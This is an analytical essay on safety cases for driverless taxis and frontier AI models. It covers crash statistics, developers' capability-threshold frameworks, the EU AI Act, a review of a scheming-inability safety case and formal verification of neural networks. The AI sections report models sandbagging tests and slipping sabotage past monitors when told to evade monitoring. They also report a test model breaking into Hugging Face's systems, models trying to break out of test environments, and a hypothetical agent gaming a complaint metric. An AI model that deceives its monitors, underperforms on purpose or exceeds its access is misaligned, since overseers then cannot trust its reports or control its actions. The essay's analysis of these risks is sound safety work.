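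These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the only condition for approval, but they leave "careful and competent" vague. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining this more concretely, as a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the British draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers.

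### How often driverless taxis crash

Waymo is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human crash rate is for the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. IIHS made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024.

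| Comparison | Type of crash | Taxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| IIHS | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

The intervals are approximate. They reflect only chance variation in the number of taxi crashes in each row (about 182, 80, 3 and 64), not errors in the human rates, which could matter more. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

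The methods behind Waymo's figures have been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied them to 56.7 million miles and found an 85% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large reduction for a different type of crash over an earlier period. The results differ greatly in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes.

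Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless vehicles often being empty, not from better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was inside the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. In a comparison of more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. Excluding empty vehicles raised the driverless share to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they opened fell by a similar amount. This is a good reply, and empty cars do spare people from injury, but the injury rate alone exaggerates how well the taxis drive.

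The taxis seem to be less likely than human drivers both to hit the car in front and to be hit from behind. Jang found that in more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the car in front about an eighth as often as another car hit them, whereas human drivers did both equally often. This could be because the taxis avoid hitting other cars by braking so abruptly that other cars hit them, but IIHS found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's taxis 40% less often than into the back of cars with human drivers. Rear-end crashes still account for almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

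The comparisons also exclude motorways, none of Waymo's cities has much snow, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. Most importantly, the benchmark is an average over all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the British and UN standards refer to a careful and competent driver. The British draft says that comparisons should use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. If their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 64%. An operator with a smaller advantage over the average driver might not meet the legal standard.

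### Releasing in stages

An operator that is unsure of its safety case can limit the harm from a mistake by starting small. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. Each expansion is a new decision to accept residual risk, made with more evidence than the last. Similarly, Britain has started a pilot programme to gather evidence under controlled conditions before wider use, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles* (2026).

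Staged release works best if the operator decides in advance what would make it pause. Suppose the operator's safety case predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the operator agrees to pause if its taxis have three or more in their first million miles in a new city. If the prediction is right, there is only about a 3% chance of an unnecessary pause. If the true rate is 4 per million, slightly worse than the average human driver, there is about a 76% chance of a pause. The operator would still miss the problem about a quarter of the time, so the next stage needs its own limit.

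The size of the fleet determines how much harm happens before anyone can react. At 4 injury crashes per million miles, 50 taxis driving 150 miles a day each would have about one a month, and a fleet of 2,000 would have 36 a month. But the small fleet would need more than four months to cover its first million miles, so starting with a small fleet also delays the evidence. When the operator changes the software, it also has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

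### Whether makers argue towards the answer they want

A maker stands to lose a lot of money if its safety case fails, so it has an incentive to look for evidence that the vehicle is safe and to interpret doubtful results favourably. It may do this without being dishonest. The taxi operator in the Austin example could report the record for all four cities, and every number in its case would be correct. A maker that sets its own acceptance criteria can also choose ones it expects to meet.

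Crash reports to the US regulator suggest that makers' accounts can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model recognised this in only 7. Jang attributes the errors to the way the operators described the crashes. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the description did not mention the police. Some of these omissions may be innocent, since the form already had a field for that information, but a reviewer who read only the descriptions would be misled.

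Defenders of safety cases can answer that every method of approval relies partly on information from the maker, and that a written argument at least gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Reviewers can check each warrant, ask for missing counter-evidence and request more tests. Crash data provide another check once the vehicle is in use, and IIHS could do its own analysis because the crash reports were public. These replies are convincing only if someone independent examines the case and has the power to reject it. It would also help if regulators agreed to the acceptance criteria before the results came in.

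The SELF DRIVE Act is weak on this point. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing in January 2026 that its draft did not require makers to submit their safety cases routinely. Under the text introduced in February, the regulator would see a case only by asking for it. Supporters can reply that makers know the regulator could ask at any time and that injured people could still sue, but lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt. The bill would also let a safety case that perhaps no official had read stop a state from banning a vehicle. Requiring makers to submit their cases before sale would fix much of this, if the regulator had enough staff to review them.

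### The public as part of the experiment

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to the whole approach. He studied the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, which relies on operational design domains, scenario tests and surveillance after release. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it, and turns the public into subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory". He argues that regulators never resolve the uncertainty before approval, and keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards. His criticism also fits the UN regulation, which combines the same elements.

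Important evidence does arrive only after release, as the Austin example shows. The main argument against delaying release is that human drivers keep causing deaths in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study, based on modelling, which found that introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument holds only if there is some evidence that the vehicles are already safer, so it cannot justify releasing a vehicle whose safety nobody has estimated.

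It is harder to justify the risk to people who have not consented to it. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist does not choose to be near a driverless taxi. Cyclists never consented to share the road with learner drivers either, but most people accept that risk because learners are supervised and their numbers are limited. The average crash rate could be lower even if one group faced a higher risk, so the British draft would not allow a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's record is reassuring so far. Its taxis had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. Crash counts leave out other harms, such as stopped taxis blocking traffic.

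Eriksson's objection is strongest against operators that do not publish their mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. People who share the road with such vehicles bear the risk of the experiment, and nobody outside the company can tell them how often the vehicles crash per mile. The SELF DRIVE Act would correct this by requiring mileage reports, but the requirement would end after five years, perhaps just as some newer operators were starting to expand.

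## Matching safeguards to measured capabilities

The operator of a driverless taxi can count its crashes per mile and compare them with those of human drivers. A general-purpose language model has no comparable record. One customer uses it to summarise letters and another gives it control of a company's servers, and the developer doesn't know in advance what customers will connect it to. An operational design domain (ODD) that allowed all of these uses would exclude very little.

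Developers of these models therefore start from the worst outcomes and ask whether a model could bring them about. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it needs no safeguards against doing so, however people use it; otherwise, the developer has to add them. Testing for a handful of dangerous abilities is much easier than testing every possible use. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build, how they test them and whether they will hold a model back.

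### From a named harm to a release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for doing this, and the procedure is roughly the same:

1. The developer names severe harms and works out how a model could contribute to each.
2. It sets capability thresholds for the abilities involved.
3. It tests each new model, leaving a margin for abilities that the tests miss or that appear before the next round.
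4. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, block them with separate software, restrict who has access or protect the model's weights from theft.
5. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company publishes an account of the decision.

The frameworks differ in what they cover and in what happens when a threshold is reached. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and recent OpenAI statements, and an outside review's description of Google DeepMind's framework.

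| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Misuse, AI research, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) |
| Thresholds | Four, each described in words | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
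| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a public analysis of the risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | An assessment that must find the risk acceptable before outside release |

The margin in the third step is hard to set. Google DeepMind puts its alert thresholds below the dangerous level. If a model stays under them, the company assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will also be safe. This works only if abilities grow no faster than expected between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the effective scale of training, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it. Also in 2024, the company disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best (Anthropic,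 2026). Such omissions can make a model look less capable than it is.

### What changed in the latest versions

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, worked much like a conventional safety requirement. It specified the safeguards for each level of ability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

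Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

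The argument is coherent, but every developer in a close race could use it. Crossing a threshold now guarantees less than it did in 2023. In exchange, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge significant risks even when competitors' models pose them too. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company's board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for it.

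The automated-research threshold shows how hard it is to define an ability. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in a way that is likely to accelerate further. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, the total yearly gain is a factor of 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a yearly gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

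This definition had left open whether steady progress would count if it held only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided in the July revision that it would not. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

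Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current on 2 December, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI is rewriting its own framework because of what happened with two of its models in the summer of 2026.

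### One threshold, from test to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, for its hacking risk. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests and expert assessments could not rule this out. The company isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Applying controls while a capability is still uncertain builds a safety margin into the decision.

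In further testing, Astra solved everything in one public benchmark, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against well-protected software. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI then had to protect against two dangers: people misusing the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. Against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added software that detects abuse and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Against unwanted actions, it strengthened the model's training and added monitors that read its reasoning and can stop a task. Two of the results were:

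| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

Both are large improvements, though neither shows that the remaining risk is small. If each attempt to bypass the refusals had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The other safeguards would then have to stop the attack. How much the zero in the second row shows depends on the number of trials. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in 100 trials. A model might also behave better because it notices it is being tested.

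OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. This weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on. It also weakens the tests, since their results are a reliable guide to a model's abilities only if the model is trying.

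The threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company delayed work, limited access and added monitoring during training that increases the computing required by about 20%. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided how much risk was acceptable, without giving a number for it. In the military procedure described earlier, a representative of the users has to concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. OpenAI's framework has a Safety Advisory Group, but its members are OpenAI's own leaders.

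The approach had already failed with a different model. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running the new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Any safeguard that depends on measured ability stays off when the measurement is too low. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but the model was not running behind them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned rewrite on 18 August, so OpenAI approved Astra under a framework that it had already decided to replace.

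### What European law requires

These frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. But GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the frameworks.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models already on the market in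 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or how much risk is acceptable. Under a voluntary code of practice, providers define their own levels of risk and report to the Commission when they release a model. European law requires the assessment and gives an outside authority the power to question it, but the provider still proposes the standard.

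### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

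Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, assessed this argument as safety engineers would. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the clear structure and the thoughtful tests, but most of the usual supporting work was missing:

| What safety engineers expect | What the reviewers found |
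|---|---|
| A definition of the system | The tested models, without the tools, memory or users of the real deployment |
| A hazard log | Three threat models in narrative form: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions |
| An argument that the list of hazards is complete | None |
| A target for acceptable risk | None |
| Tests linked to safety requirements | Detailed tests, without requirements or confidence levels |
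| A summary of residual risk | None |
| Conditions under which the case expires | It covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit |

The case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android, and Gmail. The number of ways to cause harm depends greatly on which was meant.

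The expiry conditions matter because the argument depends on the agent lacking certain abilities. The developer is working to add those abilities, because an agent that understands its situation and can plan creatively is a better product. Barrett and colleagues think the case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They also challenged Google DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind based this claim on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm, but two software faults caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes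 and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar definition, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the premise as written. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the case concerns deliberate sabotage, but the premise still fails because a scheming model could make a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

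The review has limits. The reviewers couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for approvals. They had little contact with the company, which may have kept an unpublished hazard log. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as a check on the developer's bias. Even so, the review shows that a developer can argue clearly about a model's abilities without saying how much risk remains.

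Later documents address some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues explicitly that its threat modelling is sufficient, lists limitations and assesses the overall risk. In its main claims, it rates the dangers with words such as "low" and "unlikely", which are harder to check against later experience than numbers would be.

### Accidents and harms outside the list

Critics object that capability thresholds don't cover most of what safety engineers work on. An agent can delete a customer's only copy of a database without having any dangerous capability. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and destroy something irreplaceable in one task per million. That makes 10 losses a day, or 3,650 a year, and none would involve crossing a capability threshold, because every useful agent can delete files. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions on real websites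 that were ordinary failures of this kind.

The frameworks deliberately exclude such harms. Anthropic reserves its policy for outcomes such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with lesser harms elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind paper whose definition of "severe harm" explicitly excludes a self-driving car crash, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. None of the harms in the taxi's safety case would meet that definition.

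The lists can also miss severe harms. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, the only danger for which OpenAI has declared a model Critical. Google DeepMind's framework does not cover mistakes, harms that arise from many agents interacting, or a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

Developers can reply that a conventional list of hazards would do even worse. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries and known ways of failing, which developers of general-purpose models lack because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An analyst could never list every hazard of such a model, and a list that looked complete might give false confidence.

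This reply is a good reason not to expect a complete list, but a poor reason to keep no list. Barrett and colleagues identified several routes to severe harm in a few months of part-time work, from outside the company. The reply also applies mainly to methods that start from component failures. It applies much less to STPA, which starts from losses, because "the customer loses data" is a loss whatever the model turns out to be capable of.

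Much of the problem also disappears once the agent has a particular use. A company that connects an agent to a payment system knows which accounts the agent can reach and who checks its work, so it can analyse hazards in the usual way. The company would still depend on the developer to warn it about severe abilities and tell it about changes. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may update a model without telling the companies that rely on it. Developers that use agents for their own research also know the tools, staff and oversight involved, so they could keep a hazard log and set a risk target for that use. Google DeepMind's safety case was about internal use of this kind.

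## Requiring a proof or a numerical bound on harm before use

Some computer scientists think an agent that could do serious damage should not be used until its developer has proved it safe or shown that the probability of harm is below an agreed limit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without quantifying the remaining risk, which these scientists would not accept for such an agent.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare such agents with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which must pass strict certification. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better. They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of confidence in an agent's safety, because testers can miss a serious fault. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT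 for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

The comparison with aviation only partly supports the case made by Dalrymple and colleagues. DO-178C requires neither a proof nor a failure rate, so they would hold learned agents to a stricter standard than airliner software. They have good reason to, because engineers can read conventional code, and because the worst accidents that Dalrymple and colleagues worry about are far larger than the loss of an aircraft. They would apply the standard only above some threshold of risk or capability.

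### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A "guaranteed safe" system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs three things besides the agent:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, including what the developers are unsure about.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a method that produces a proof that the agent meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

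For the uncrewed aircraft, the world model might contain the equations of flight and allow any wind up to 15 m/s. The specification might be that the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace on fewer than one flight in a million. The verifier would have to establish this for every wind in the range, including those nobody tested. It could analyse the policy in advance or check each action before the aircraft carries it out.

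Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of cause and effect that experts have audited |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, which another AI system interprets | Logical formulas that people have written or audited |
| Verifier | A set of tests | A formal proof or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

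A guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the aircraft's controller takes ten steps a second, this lower bound is 99% over ten seconds but only 37% over about 17 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if the developers use the new check to correct the model.

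### What has been built since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he cancelled the part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI systems because he expected ordinary models to acquire the necessary skills soon. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and will apply them to cybersecurity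 first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

A verified firewall would usefully limit what a hostile agent could break into, but it would not bound what the agent tries to do. The world models needed for such a bound are still mostly a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls them challenging to construct, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents formally analysable learned models as a vision for the next generation of agents.

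### What verifying a neural network proves

Researchers have made more progress on verifying a network by itself, without a model of the world around it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the task as proving that

for every input x in X, the output f(x) has property ψ

where f is the network and X is a chosen region of inputs. A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in the region.

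A tiny network adapted from their paper shows how a tool can do this. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose the tool has to prove that z never exceeds 3.

The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both y₁ and y₂ range from −2 to 2, so the method puts z between −4 and 4, which is too wide to prove the property. The true range of z is −2 to 2, because z always equals 2x₁, but the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. A better tool tracks how both depend on the inputs. Alternatively, it can halve the range of each input and apply the simple method to the four pieces separately. The maximum it calculates for z is then at most 3 on every piece, which proves the property.

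Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for five inputs and over a million for twenty. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools that save time by using only approximate ranges sometimes return "unknown".

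The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers represented it with 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as a sharp left turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching.

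Those checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that by 2026 three tools could settle all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is useful because it gives the designers a specific encounter to investigate.

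Even if all 186 properties held, the aircraft could still collide, because each proof covers a single piece of advice. To show that two aircraft stay apart, engineers also have to model how the aircraft responds to the advice, what the intruder does next and how wrong the sensors might be.

### The scale reached by 2026

The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including these:

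| Network | Parameters | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Flight is stable within a given region | 68 proved, 12 disproved |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 proved |
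| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to any of the pixels do not change the label | 123 of 200 proved |

The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's design as well as its size. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but their design is harder to analyse. They also label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, so a proof that small changes to an image don't affect its label doesn't show that the network works.

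Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These results should be treated with caution because the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a borderline proof may not hold on the actual machine.

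Language models, on which software agents depend, are much harder to verify. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verifying every sequence is infeasible unless the inputs have structure that a tool can exploit.

Researchers have therefore tried to verify much narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of the samples. These certificates are not proofs, because they rely on a safety factor of 2 that the researchers chose after a factor of 1.5 allowed some false certificates. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified how a specially modified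 GPT-2 closes quotation marks, but only for a stated set of inputs, and found a counterexample outside that set. Neither result comes close to guaranteeing that an agent will avoid a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong file.

### When machines write the proofs

AI systems wrote very large computer-checked mathematical proofs in 2026. The cost of skilled labour has long been a reason not to verify software, but AI is removing it. Developers don't have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for people to examine thoroughly.

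AI can also write programs together with proofs that they meet a specification. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in the programming language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. He expected the rates to improve soon.

Verification tools are also getting easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made one called Vibecheck in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. It came second in the 2026 competition with no penalties, while the winner had one. But verification tools can have bugs, so Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce proofs that other software can check.

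Making proofs easier to produce does not fix a bad specification. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof of that would be valid. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI system that writes the program, the specification and the proof could make this mistake without the proof checker detecting it. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions.

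A proof also cannot establish that the world model is true. In the quadrotor problem, the model of the aircraft's motion is a small neural network trained to approximate the real physics. The tools proved that the controller is stable under this approximation. Only measurements can show how close the approximation is to a real quadrotor, and AI does not reduce the effort of flight tests as it does the effort of proofs.

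### Whether anyone can specify harm

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that verifying a network requires a mathematical definition of correct behaviour, and that if people could write one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". For example, developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

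Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a self-driving taxi's developers can require that it hit nobody without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This is a good answer for physical collisions, but the difficulty is then in the world model, which has to include how often the detector misses people.

Harm is hard to define for a general-purpose assistant, because whether advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, finances and plans. Developers could substitute something measurable, but a capable agent may satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent that must keep complaints low could make the complaint form harder to find.

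Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. Training with a reward needs one, but STPA does not, because it starts from losses described in ordinary language. A proof covers only what is in the formal statement, and people may mistake it for a guarantee against other harms too.

### People and open environments

Modelling people is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier would check every behaviour in the set.

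A taxi that is travelling at 10 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. A person running at 3 m/s can cover 7.5 metres in that time. If the model allows anyone to run in any direction, the taxi would have to slow down whenever a pedestrian was within 7.5 metres of its path, which on a city street is most of the time. To let it drive normally, its developers have to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there. The guarantee then depends, again, on street data about how often people don't.

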